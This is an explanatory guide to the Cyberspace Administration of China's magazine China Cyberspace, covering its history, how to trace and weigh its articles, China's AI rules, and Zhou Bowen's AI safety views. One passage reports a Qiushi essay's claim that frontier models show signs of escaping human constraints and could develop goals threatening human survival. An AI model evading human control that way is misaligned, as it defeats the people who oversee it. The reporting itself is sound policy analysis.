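# China Cyberspace (中国网信): the Cyberspace Administration of China's magazine and how to read it on AI

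## What the magazine is and who publishes it

China Cyberspace (中国网信) is the policy magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that regulates online content, data and public AI services in China. It prints texts by political leaders, official explanations of internet policy, and essays by outside experts and company heads. The CAC launched it under this name in March 2022 as the successor to an older magazine, New Media (网络传播). Readers outside China mostly encounter it through newsletters and think-tank papers that cite an article as a sign of what the Chinese government thinks about AI. For example, *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), a June briefing for subscribers from the consultancy Trivium China, reported that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had used the latest issue to argue against treating AI safety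 as an afterthought.

### The regulator and the Party commission

The CAC is one organisation with two names. It is the CAC (国家网信办) as a state regulator and the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网信办) as a Communist Party organ. Translators at CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe the CAC's title as the office's "public regulatory-body name". The Commission is the Party body under Xi Jinping that sets internet policy. It began as a leading group, which first met in 2014 with Xi in the chair. The Party made the group a commission in 2018 to tighten central control, according to *互联网这一关必须要过* (2026) ("The internet is a test we must pass"), an article on the Beijing news site Qianlong.

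Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文) heads the organisation under both names and is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Zhuang still held all three posts on 1 December 2026, when the CAC's website reprinted Zhuang (2026), *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* ("Serving the country and benefiting the people through better governance of the online ecosystem"), an article from the Party's theory journal Qiushi. Because the regulator and the Party office share a head and staff, their publications can't be clearly separated. The cover of the first issue of China Cyberspace credited both names.

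The CAC matters for AI because it led the work on China's binding rules for recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media ("deep synthesis" in the Chinese rules, 2022) and generative AI (2023). In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) judged the CAC the clear leader among the agencies involved. Other ministries co-signed the first two sets of rules, but the CAC alone issued the April 2023 draft on generative AI. The final text, the Interim Measures, followed that summer.

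Sheehan also expected this lead to weaken once regulation moved beyond online content, the CAC's core area, but that has not obviously happened. The newsletter AI Safety in China still called the CAC the country's lead AI regulator when it covered the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described how, after the generative AI rules, the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law and instead kept its influence through TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which publishes a framework on AI risks. In the December 2026 article, Zhuang wrote that governance now extends from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents.

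The magazine gives one agency's view of advanced AI, not that of the whole Chinese government, and the CAC came to the subject through its control of online information. Its first AI rules dealt with recommendation feeds and deepfakes. Other parts of the government have also written about AI, sometimes before the CAC did. In September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to always remain under human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) takes this as the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy, though the statement came from one ministry and was not binding.

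Its guiding slogan, "cyber power" (网络强国), reflects this. The phrase, which some translators render as "cyber superpower", is the Party's name for a China strong in internet technology and firmly in control of its internet. It is older than the magazine's present name. Triolo, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, translated a Qiushi article on the goal by a then unknown body under the CAC. English readers tend to miss the part about control. Xi left little doubt about it in November 2025, when he said, in a remark Zhuang quotes twice, that a Party that cannot pass the test of the internet cannot pass the test of staying in power. When an article in the magazine recommends something "to build a cyber power", the phrase can refer to supporting the AI industry or to censoring its products, and the reader has to read further to find out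 which the author means.

### From New Media to China Cyberspace

New Media predates the Party body that later supervised it. The July 2017 issue is number 164, and the magazine came out monthly, on the 28th. If it never skipped a month, the numbering began around the end of 2003. According to the same issue, the magazine had passed to the CAC and the office of the Party's leading group, in line with central policy on managing the internet.

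New Media (网络传播, 2017) described itself in that issue's masthead as a guiding publication for cyberspace work nationwide (全国网信工作指导性刊物). Its job was to publicise and interpret the intentions of the leading group, and to give internet administrators, people in the industry and researchers a basis for decisions. "Guiding" here means that local cyberspace officials and the editors of news websites should read the magazine to learn what their superiors want, though the word has no legal force.

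The old magazine was in large part a trade journal for state media. It published a monthly ranking of official news websites, and in November 2015 the CAC's website, 中国网信网 (2015), reported that People's Daily Online had dropped from first place to fourth. The lead feature in July 2017 celebrated the army's ninetieth anniversary and the online publicity for it.

But the issue also carried three commissioned essays by legal scholars on the planned Hangzhou Internet Court, which a Party leading group had approved on 26 June. One of the scholars, Liu Jinrui, had not seen the plan and remarked that its text was still unpublished. Liu raised practical problems, such as whether a litigant whose connection failed during an online hearing should count as absent. The essay was informed commentary on a decision already taken, not a reliable guide to the court's rules. The same caution applies to many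 expert essays on AI in the magazine's later issues.

The CAC announced the new Chinese name on its WeChat account on 5 January 2022. According to Stella Chen of the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, the CAC promised deeper study of Xi Jinping Thought, readings of the Commission's work and decisions, and general knowledge about cyberspace, in support of building a cyber power. The new name is closer to the CAC's own, since both of the CAC's short names contain 网信 (*wangxin*), the usual contraction of "cybersecurity and informatisation".

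Trivium China's *The CAC’s new zine* (2022), a briefing from Monday 21 March, dates the first issue to the previous Friday, 18 March 2022. That Monday, People's Daily Online ran a headline about the issue across the top of its site, and Xinhua, the state news agency, made it the top story. The China Media Project (2022) observed that none of the main stories beside it on Xinhua's site were about the war in Ukraine.

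This coverage mostly reflects the importance of one article rather than the magazine's standing. The article's headline described a record of internet policy with Xi "leading at the helm", and it ran a few months before the Party congress at which Xi was to seek a third term. The state media were promoting Xi, and they would hardly have given as much space to a professor's essay on algorithm audits. The episode does show that the CAC could count on the two main state news sites to carry its leading texts.

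Zhuang describes the magazine's purpose more fully in a letter in the first issue. In part of the letter, Zhuang professes loyalty to Xi as the Party's core, using a numbered formula ("four consciousnesses", "four confidences", "two safeguards") that officials were then repeating everywhere. Zhuang also restates the goal of a cyber power. Pekingnology's *Which Chinese company landed on Internet regulator's flagship magazine*, a newsletter post, translates the passage that sets out the magazine's tasks. China Cyberspace is to be a forum for studying and spreading the Party's theories, "an important channel for publicizing and interpreting" the Commission's major decisions, and a platform for exchange on research, innovation and practice.

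The tasks require different kinds of text. An article that interprets a decision of the Commission rests on the authority of that decision, while a contribution to an exchange rests only on that of its author and the editors' view that it was worth printing. Zhuang's letter provides for both, so an argument in the magazine is not the CAC's position just because the CAC owns the magazine.

### Publisher, departments and frequency

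The CAC oversees the magazine, and the China Academy of Cyberspace (中国网络空间研究院) publishes it. Oversight (主管) is a formal role in Chinese publishing, and the body that holds it answers for a periodical's political line. In 2017 New Media's own editorial office edited and published the magazine, so the relaunch moved production to a research institute. Chen describes the Academy as a "new think tank" dating from 2015 that supports research on internet policy and regulation.

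On 4 November 2026 the Academy presented its annual reports on the internet in China and in the world at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, for the tenth year running (Xinhua, *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布*, 2026). The volume on China takes Xi's thinking on cyber power as its guide and covers AI policy, the AI industry and the governance of AI risks. The Academy's researchers therefore have their own outlet for surveys of AI policy besides the magazine.

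For the relaunch the CAC announced four departments:

| Department | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Directions (风向) | Reports on the CAC's work and readings of policy |
| Monthly Reports (月报) | Context and political analysis for the month's biggest reports |
| Public Opinion Sphere (舆论场) | Research on public opinion online |
| Exploration (探索) | Academic research and discussion within the industry |

None of these departments was new. The July 2017 issue of New Media already used all four names, and its editors introduced Directions in almost the same words, as the place for frontline reports on cyberspace work and interpretation of internet policy. The essays on the Hangzhou court appeared there. It is unconfirmed whether current issues still use these departments. An article's department, where one is given, is a modest clue to its purpose. Exploration suggests a contribution to debate, while Directions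 suggests a link to current policy, although Liu's essay shows that an outsider without access to the policy text could appear there too.

Accounts differ on how often the magazine appears. Chen called New Media a monthly in January 2022, and two months later the China Media Project called the relaunched magazine a quarterly. Pekingnology found the fourth issue already out in July 2022, which is close to a monthly schedule; a quarterly that started in March would have reached its fourth issue only in December. The price also suggests a monthly. A subscription cost 420 yuan a year, or 35 yuan an issue for a monthly and 105 for a quarterly, and New Media had sold for 10 yuan in 2017. The better guess for 2022 is that the magazine was monthly or nearly so, though the CAC may have changed the frequency since.

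The magazine may not have an official English name. Chen understood in January 2022 that the English title would stay New Media, but the first issue's cover, unlike earlier covers, had no English. The China Media Project suggested that the omission might reflect Xi's call for "cultural confidence". Trivium China called the magazine "China Net Communications" and its predecessor "Internet Broadcast" in March 2022, but by June 2026 it was using "China Cyberspace", now the most common translation. Searching for the Chinese title, 中国网信, is safer, but the CAC's website (中国网信网) and WeChat account (网信中国) have similar names, and texts credited to them did not necessarily appear in the magazine.

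### Safety or security: the word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Its meaning is clear in fixed compounds such as 网络安全 (cybersecurity) and 国家安全 (national security). Next to "AI" or "algorithm" it can mean either, so the translator has to choose. Sheehan translates the name of a document that the CAC requires from companies as "algorithm security self-assessment report" and adds that "safety" would also be correct.

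Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change what a sentence seems to be about. On 8 September 2026, shortly before China's annual cybersecurity week, the state news portal 中国网's page for the event, *2026年国家网络安全宣传周* (2026), listed a headline that cited the Commission's office as saying that AI currently faces five main kinds of *anquan* risk. An English reader who follows AI will think of systems that fail, mislead their users or escape human control if the word is translated as "safety", but of hackers, stolen data and threats to the state if it is translated as "security". The occasion favours "security", but the Chinese word covers both, and only the list of five risks can show which the officials meant.

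Some translators keep both "safety" and "security". When China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China wrote that the state would strengthen "safety/security oversight". Its summary of an essay on national security used "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" for the aim for new technologies. The slash is clumsy, but it shows that the original is ambiguous. A report that the regulator's magazine has called for "AI safety" hides this ambiguity, but readers can resolve it by checking which harms the article names. In the 2026 issue, according to Trivium China, Zhou Bowen complains that companies build their models first and add guardrails afterwards. "Safety" is a fair translation there because his complaint is about how developers make the models.

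## Finding an article and judging whose view it states

English-language reports that "the regulator's magazine" has called for something often leave out the author's name and post. To find these details, a reader has to locate the Chinese text, confirm that China Cyberspace printed it, work out what kind of text it is, and look for the same wording in higher-ranking documents. These steps are best done in order, because the author's standing matters little if the article came from another journal.

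### Tracing the Chinese original

A search should start with the author's name in Chinese characters, the magazine's Chinese title and one or two key terms. An English headline translated back into Chinese rarely matches the original title.

The first place to look is the CAC's website. It once carried at least one complete issue of the magazine's predecessor, the July 2017 issue of New Media, which survives in the Internet Archive, but it is unconfirmed whether the CAC posts whole issues of China Cyberspace. The next place is WeChat, where the CAC announced the renaming on its own account. New Media had a separate account, so it is worth checking for a magazine account as well. State media reprints are a good source of texts about Xi, but a professor's essay is more likely to be available through the author's university or laboratory.

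All of these may fail. New Media forbade reprinting or excerpting its articles without permission, and if China Cyberspace has the same rule, some essays may exist only on paper. A library can then search by the periodical's serial number. New Media's was CN 11-5195/G2, but the number may have changed with the name.

After finding an article, the reader should note its title, author, issue and date, and copy the author's official position from the Chinese text. When People's Daily (2025) interviewed Zhuang Rongwen, it used his Party title, head of the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网信办主任), but an English translation called him director of the CAC. This change is harmless because Zhuang holds both posts. With a less familiar author, a changed title could hide whether the person works for a Party organ, a ministry or a university.

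An English summary is useful for finding out that an article exists, but it is a mistake to rely on one behind a paywall. For instance, Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026) reported in June that Zhuang had published a signed essay in the journal Study of Xi Jinping Economic Thought (习近平经济思想研究). Without a subscription, a reader learns that the essay is about building the digital economy and pairing growth with protection against risk, but the text breaks off as Trivium turns to a particular line. The headline's emphasis on critical infrastructure is Trivium's, and a reader would need the original essay to tell whether Zhuang shared it.

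### Confirming where the article appeared

Chinese official websites mix their own material with reprints, and the source line (来源) under the headline is the main way to tell them apart. Three items on the website of the Party journal Qiushi show the differences:

- Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), has the source line 《求是》2026/22, meaning issue 22 of the journal itself.
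- Chen Zhimin (2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three paths for China to lead global AI governance"), has the line 人民日报, because the essay comes from People's Daily.
- Qiushi's website (2026), in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), has only the line 求是网, the name of the website.

The third item is an extract from Qing Yuan's essay. The website's editors republished the first part, on the dangers of AI and the obstacles to governing it, eleven days later under another byline. They left out the quotations from Xi and all of the proposals, so the extract is gloomier than the journal version. Citation software doesn't help, because the metadata of all three items list Xinhua's website as the source.

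The same problem arises on the CAC's website. Zhuang's article of December 2026 appears there but comes from Qiushi. The site also carries expert interpretations (专家解读), in which outside experts comment on a new rule. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) quotes an analysis that the CAC reposted after it issued rules on online audio and video in 2019, whose author commended the agency for responding to what the public most urgently wanted. Such commentaries can help clarify a rule, but the CAC selects them to explain and defend a decision it has already made, so they are weak evidence of what it might do next. They are articles from the magazine only if the source line gives an issue.

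### Classifying the text and its author

Most articles fall into one of four kinds:

| Kind of text | How to recognise it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership text | A speech or article by Xi or another top leader, or an official account of one | The general line that officials must follow, usually with little detail |
| Article by a serving official | A byline with a current post at the CAC or another agency | How the official's agency explains its work and priorities |
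| Unsigned editorial report | No byline, or only that of the editorial office | What the editors want cyberspace officials to notice or imitate |
| Outside expert's essay | A byline with a university, laboratory or company | The author's own argument, and that the editors found it fit to print |

A serving official's bureau matters as well as their rank. The CAC has more than a dozen bureaus, and the bureau that collects public comments on a draft has often written it. On this basis, Sheehan attributes the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis to the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law (网络法治局), and the draft on generative AI to the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau (网络安全协调局). An article on generative AI from the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau would therefore deserve close reading.

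Some bylines don't fit the table. The author can be an institution, as with the 2017 article on cyber power that Triolo and colleagues translated. An institution under the CAC is closer to an official than to an outside expert. Qing Yuan's byline in Qiushi lists no post and may be a pen name. If it is, it is safer to treat the essay as the journal's own text.

The easiest mistake is probably to attribute an expert's view to the regulator. The magazine's contributors are a mixed group, and according to Pekingnology even Elon Musk has appeared in it. A Chinese professor's essay isn't necessarily CAC policy either, although the professor may have more to do with policy than the byline suggests. Sheehan found that the CAC may consult over a hundred experts on one regulation, asking some for general comments and others to draft parts of the text. The CAC doesn't always publish their names, but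 some scholars advertise their role, so the author's biography is worth checking. With so many advisers, having been consulted means little unless the author drafted the passage in question.

### Looking for the same wording in higher documents

The last step is to search for the article's distinctive phrases in leaders' speeches, Central Committee documents and binding rules. Stock slogans don't help because everyone repeats them.

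Qing Yuan's essay repeats Xi almost word for word without quotation marks or attribution. It calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Chen had quoted nearly the same sentence as Xi's in August, in an essay on the speech Xi gave at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The call for human control therefore has the highest authority in Chinese politics, which a reader could not have known from Qing Yuan's essay alone.

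In the essay's most striking passage, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan credits this warning to nobody, but also borrows from Xi without saying so, so the warning may not be original. Only the full text of the July speech could show whether it is.

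A match with a Central Committee document can also suggest that a rule is coming. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued an outline for legislation up to 2025, and Sheehan found recommendation algorithms and deepfakes deep in its long list of topics. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and on deepfakes in January 2022. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting both topics into the outline, so the leadership's instruction reflected concerns the agency had already raised.

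Exact wording can mislead, however. The outline uses "deepfakes" (深度伪造), while the rule that followed uses only "deep synthesis" (深度合成). The older term appears in an article the CAC published alongside the rule. The rules on recommendation algorithms, the first of China's binding rules on AI, don't contain the term "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). A search for that term would miss them, so it is necessary to search for the technology's other names too.

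### Other outlets and their rank

Zhuang often states policy outside the CAC's magazine. Zhuang's first major statement as head of the CAC was a commentary in Qiushi in September 2018, which the Stanford project DigiChina translated in full (DigiChina's *China’s New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018)). The interview in People's Daily appeared in December 2025, the essay in Study of Xi Jinping Economic Thought in June 2026, and another article in Qiushi in December 2026. People's Daily and Qiushi address the whole Party, whereas China Cyberspace mainly serves people who work on internet policy. Zhuang's statements in these outlets are better evidence of the CAC's general direction than an expert's essay in China Cyberspace.

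They also show why it is wrong to treat silence as a position. In the interview with People's Daily, Zhuang reviewed the CAC's work over the previous five years, reporting that it had removed 814 million pieces of illegal or harmful information between 2021 and 2024 and dealt with nearly 170 million accounts. Zhuang gave AI *anquan* one clause, saying that its governance had continued to deepen, although less than three months earlier the CAC had overseen the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with more than thirty measures for developers and users by Geopolitechs' count. The interview was about the five-year plan for internet policy as a whole. If China Cyberspace prints nothing on an AI risk for several months, the CAC may likewise be dealing with it elsewhere, or the editors may have had other topics to cover.

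The reaction to Qing Yuan's essay shows how much an outlet's rank can add to the significance of a statement. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan called the essay's passage on human survival the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Chinese scientists could have written the same sentence in a specialist journal without anyone abroad taking it as news about the government.

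But the same post cautions that the essay may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and notes that it contains no call to slow AI development. The rest of the essay supports this reading. Qing Yuan devotes one sentence to the threat to survival and far more to developing countries' lack of computing power, to export controls and to the weakness of international institutions. The author wants industry to have room to experiment, and would start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and public health. The essay is good evidence that Party editors now consider extinction risk an acceptable subject, but it doesn't show that any agency plans to act on it.

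Articles in leading Party outlets sometimes come before official action. In September 2017 the website of People's Daily ran three articles in three days against recommendation algorithms and the news app Toutiao. By December the CAC's Beijing branch had summoned Toutiao's managers, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. Draft rules on recommendation algorithms did not come until August 2021. Sheehan, who reconstructed this sequence, says that official media also publish articles to justify decisions already taken, and that readers can't always tell at the time which kind of article they are reading.

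### Whether outside experts influence the rules

If experts influence the CAC's rules, their essays are worth reading for hints of future policy even when they don't state the CAC's view. Most of the evidence for this influence comes from Sheehan's studies for the Carnegie Endowment. His clearest case is Article 20 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, which requires companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.

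Article 20 goes back to the work of labour sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had spent years surveying food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu drew on this research for a long report on how delivery apps' algorithms drove riders to run red lights, sometimes with fatal results. The report went viral and state media joined the criticism. In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month the market regulator and the CAC led seven agencies in telling platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm". The CAC's August draft included protections for workers, which became Article 20 in the final text.

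Advisers who helped with the draft told Sheehan that the Renwu report and the outcry had led to the provisions. This is stronger evidence than the dates, which prove little alone because riders had also been striking and the government might have acted without any research by sociologists. Sheehan doesn't name the advisers, and people who advise governments may overrate the power of research, but their testimony is first-hand. It also shows that the research needed a journalist and a great deal of public anger before it influenced the rules.

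Sheehan's other cases are less certain. Tencent's research institute promoted the term "deep synthesis" in May 2020, before state media had used it, and the CAC adopted it in January 2022, but outsiders don't know how it entered the draft. The registry in which companies must file their algorithms has at least two possible origins. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed one in 2016, while an expert the CAC consulted on the rules pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Similar wording or ideas in an essay and a later rule are therefore a reason to investigate influence but don't prove it.

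The newsletter Geopolitechs was more sceptical in September 2025. It said academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but many of their discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". This is an observer's impression, and the newsletter gives no example of a proposal that officials ignored.

The two accounts mostly don't conflict. Sheehan's cases concern rules that the CAC completed by 2022, when it was writing its first rules on algorithms and needed help with the technology. Geopolitechs was describing a later period, when the CAC issued few binding rules. Geopolitechs is also sceptical about public debate but doesn't dismiss all expert advice. The same post describes TC260 gathering input from across the AI community for the first version of its framework, and research institutes and companies helping to write the second. The accounts would conflict only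 if we took Sheehan's findings to mean that a published argument can still change a rule as easily as before. Sheehan's evidence is stronger but older, and neither source traces a rule to an essay in China Cyberspace.

It is therefore worth checking whether an expert sits on one of the bodies that do this work. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content, which drafted requirements for recommendation algorithms well before the binding rules. The committee's head, Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, became head of the alliance's committee on AI safety and security in 2023. An essay by a member of such a committee is more likely to contain ideas that regulators are already considering than one by a scholar with no part in the drafting.

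## What its articles say about AI rules and AI safety

The only confirmed article on AI in China Cyberspace is the essay on AI safety by Zhou Bowen (周伯文), director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It was in the latest issue when Trivium China reported on it on 5 June 2026, but its Chinese title and issue number are unconfirmed. The magazine has probably also published articles on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, since the CAC led the work on the rules for both, but none are confirmed.

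Two other texts from the CAC are easy to mistake for magazine articles. On 2 February 2026 Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, published a signed article on labels for AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* includes the full text. On 3 March 2022 the CAC published a commentary on the algorithm rules, and CSIS translated it as *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*. Neither translator gives China Cyberspace as the source. Both texts are useful for practice because they are dated and each deals with a single rule.

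### Comparing an article with a rule by date

An article's date limits what it can show about a rule. If the article came out before the final text, it may foreshadow the rule or belong to the debate over the draft. If it came out later, the author can only explain, defend or criticise what the CAC has already decided. The simplest check is to put the dates side by side:

| Rule | Draft | Final text | In force | Article |
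|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC commentary, 3 March 2022 |
| Generative AI (Interim Measures) | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | None confirmed in the magazine |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Yu Yonghe, 2 February 2026 |

The first issue of the relaunched magazine came out on 18 March 2022, about two and a half weeks after the algorithm rules took effect, so nothing in China Cyberspace can have foreshadowed them. An article on the rules in that issue would have been an explanation or a defence, even if its author wrote about what China "should" do. Anyone looking for early hints would have to go back to New Media in 2021.

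Even there, an article had only a short time in which it could have made a difference. The public could comment on the draft until 26 September 2021, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2021). The official order, signed by Zhuang Rongwen and the heads of three other agencies, says a CAC meeting approved the rules on 16 November, more than six weeks before the agencies issued them. An essay printed in December 2021 would have appeared before the final text but too late to change much. Magazines also take weeks to produce, so authors usually write well before the cover date.

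Comparing an article with the changes between the draft and the final text is more useful than comparing it with the whole rule. Most of a rule is already in the draft, and an author who calls for those parts afterwards may only be repeating them. The protections for workers, for example, were in the August draft. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation of the final version, includes a list of changes, one of which is that the CAC would no longer administer the rules alone. Another change, noted in the CAC's commentary, is that Article 7 of the final text requires companies to set up ethics reviews, which the draft did not. An essay from October 2021 that called for ethics reviews would therefore deserve a closer look than one that called for protecting delivery riders, though the idea could still have reached the CAC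 by another route.

The commentary came out two days after the rules took effect. Its author praises the rules as the first of their kind in the world and finds four legal principles in them, including equal emphasis on security and development. The author also explains that the CAC places extra duties on services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people because it regards them as a risk to national security. The commentary is useful for understanding the rules but gives little indication of what the CAC would do next, apart from a remark that the system for filing algorithms with the regulator still needed refinement.

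The magazine already existed when the CAC published the draft of the Interim Measures, so it could have run articles on them before or after the final text came out. An essay from May 2023 might have been an attempt to change the draft, while one from September could only have been a comment on the result. There is no confirmed article on the Interim Measures or on the April 2026 rules on human-like AI services.

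Yu's article on labels shows that a late article can also contain news. It appeared when the labelling rules had been in force for five months, and most of it defends them. Yu explains, for instance, that the CAC did not make digital watermarks compulsory because many small platforms lack the technical ability to use them, even though watermarks are robust. The CAC settled for a visible or audible label combined with a note in the file's metadata. The note has to identify only the last platform that distributed the file, because a record of every platform would cost more to store and send. For audio, the label can be the letters "AI" in Morse code.

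These explanations are more informative than Yu's evidence of success. Yu reports that the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content. In a survey a month after the rules took effect, 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed more labels and 60 percent thought they worked as a warning. The survey came from the secretariat of TC260, the committee that wrote the practical guidance on labelling. The figures suggest that large companies were complying, but they don't support Yu's claim that labels have left less room for false information, because they don't include an estimate of how much AI-generated content still circulates unlabelled.

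In the last part of the article, Yu says the CAC intends to write labelling guidelines for AI agents and digital virtual humans, work on watermarks and on ways for platforms to recognise one another's labels, and punish platforms that repeatedly refuse to comply. Yu, whose bureau handles the technical side, is explaining the labelling rules after the fact but giving early notice of the plans for agents.

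### Zhou Bowen's argument

Zhou's essay isn't tied to a single rule, so its date alone isn't enough to tell what kind of evidence it is. According to Trivium China, he complains that companies build a model first and add guardrails later. These guardrails include filters that block certain requests or answers. The usual objection to relying on them is that they leave the model itself unchanged, so anyone who gets past the filter can still obtain the harmful output.

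Trivium's headline calls Zhou a "policy advisor", which makes him sound closer to the regulator than his main post does. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter post on three leading researchers, describes Zhou's Shanghai laboratory as state-backed and one of the most active organisations in AI safety research in China. Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI at the e-commerce company JD.com. He is an outside expert to the magazine, though his laboratory depends on the state.

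Logogram warns that prominent Chinese experts sometimes repeat official messages whether or not they agree with them, but adds that they have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may also talk about safety mainly to look far-sighted. Neither explanation fits Zhou especially well, because he had been complaining for some time that work on safety lagged behind work on capabilities, and his laboratory produces a good deal of the research he calls for. He does have an interest in the matter, since his laboratory specialises in safety and would gain if China took his advice.

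Zhou's earlier proposals elsewhere are the best guide to his remedy, though the essay may go further. Logogram quotes him as wanting to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", which means dealing with safety while developing a model rather than afterwards.

Zhou's main example is a line of research at the laboratory called SafeWork. Researchers trained its best-known product, the model SafeWork-R1, first on written-out chains of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards answers it can verify. Logogram sees no clear difference between this and how other companies train their leading models. Researchers who use the phrase "safe by design" usually mean something more radical, such as a new type of system whose workings are easier to inspect or whose behaviour comes with a mathematical guarantee. Much of the other SafeWork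 research is about checking AI-written code, reducing false statements and saving computing power, which has less to do with the most serious risks.

This criticism weakens Zhou's example more than his argument. Safety training changes the model itself, unlike a filter around it, so SafeWork-R1 goes some way towards what he recommends. But according to its own report, the laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model Alibaba had already released, and improved its safety. If that counts as "making safe AI", many companies that train their models to refuse dangerous requests could say they already do it, and Zhou would need a stricter definition to show what they are doing wrong.

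### The AI-45° Law

Zhou's best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law". On a graph with a model's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis, progress should follow a 45-degree line, so that every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. A flatter line means that safety is falling behind. Taken literally, safety running far ahead of capability would also depart from the law, so it is a call for balance rather than maximum caution.

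Although it is called a law, it is a recommendation. Safety and capability have no common unit, so anyone can change the angle of the line by rescaling one axis. To use the law, a regulator would first have to decide how to measure both.

The laboratory has begun to measure the risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) assessed leading models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and deception, guided by the AI-45° Law. They sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, needs stronger protections for a yellow-zone model, and should suspend development or release of a red-zone model. They placed none of the models they tested in the red zone. These zones are far more useful to a regulator than a 45° angle. They also avoid the problem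 of the missing unit, because they set limits for each kind of risk and don't plot overall safety against overall capability.

The paper that sets out the AI-45° Law also contains a plan for reaching it, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The ladder has three layers:

- **Approximate alignment** covers basic training that makes a model behave more or less as its developers intend.
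- **Intervention** covers methods for inspecting a model and correcting it more precisely.
- **Reflection** covers methods by which a model examines its own conduct and improves its understanding of human values.

Zhou and his co-authors expected developers to rely more on intervention and reflection as models became more autonomous. Logogram doubts that the ladder is a workable plan. The ladder puts similar training methods on different layers, and some of its entries, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are research goals rather than techniques a company could apply. It is also unclear how well the listed methods would work on a human-level system.

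The 2026 essay and the AI-45° Law make related but different claims. The law concerns how much safety there should be at each level of capability, and the essay, on Trivium's account, when developers should work on it. A company that added its protections at the very end could still satisfy the law if they were good enough, and one that thought about safety from the first day could still fail to satisfy it. Zhou presumably believes that late additions are never good enough for powerful models, which would connect the two claims, but that is a technical claim and needs its own evidence.

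State media had taken up the law well before the essay appeared. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development*, published in English on 1 August 2025, presented it as a contribution to AI development worldwide. Logogram argues that Chinese scientists' warnings are not a show for foreigners, since most appear in Chinese, for Chinese audiences. That holds for most of the speeches it cites, but the AI-45° Law was evidently used for both Chinese and foreign audiences. Xinhua's coverage shows that the slogan was politically acceptable, but not that an agency had adopted it.

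### What was already policy

The general idea of balance was in official language long before Zhou expressed it as an angle. Equal emphasis on security and development is one of the four principles in the CAC's commentary of March 2022, and Yu used a similar formula in 2026. In these texts, though, "development" mostly means the growth of the digital economy, and *anquan* (security or safety) covers far more than a model's behaviour. An official can therefore accept the formula without accepting that each gain in a model's capability requires an equal gain in its safety.

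The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is no more specific. China added it on 28 October 2025, about seven months before Trivium reported on Zhou's essay. It commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which sets out tasks for the state. It also notes that the article creates no new binding obligations, so a company that trains a model before considering safety does not violate it.

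TC260's Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is closer to Zhou's argument. It separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models and training data, from those that arise when people use it, and addresses part of its guidance to developers. TC260 also added preventing loss of control to the Framework's principles. So before Zhou's essay, official advice already included the idea that some dangers come from how a company makes a model, and that developers should deal with them at that stage. But companies can ignore the Framework without penalty.

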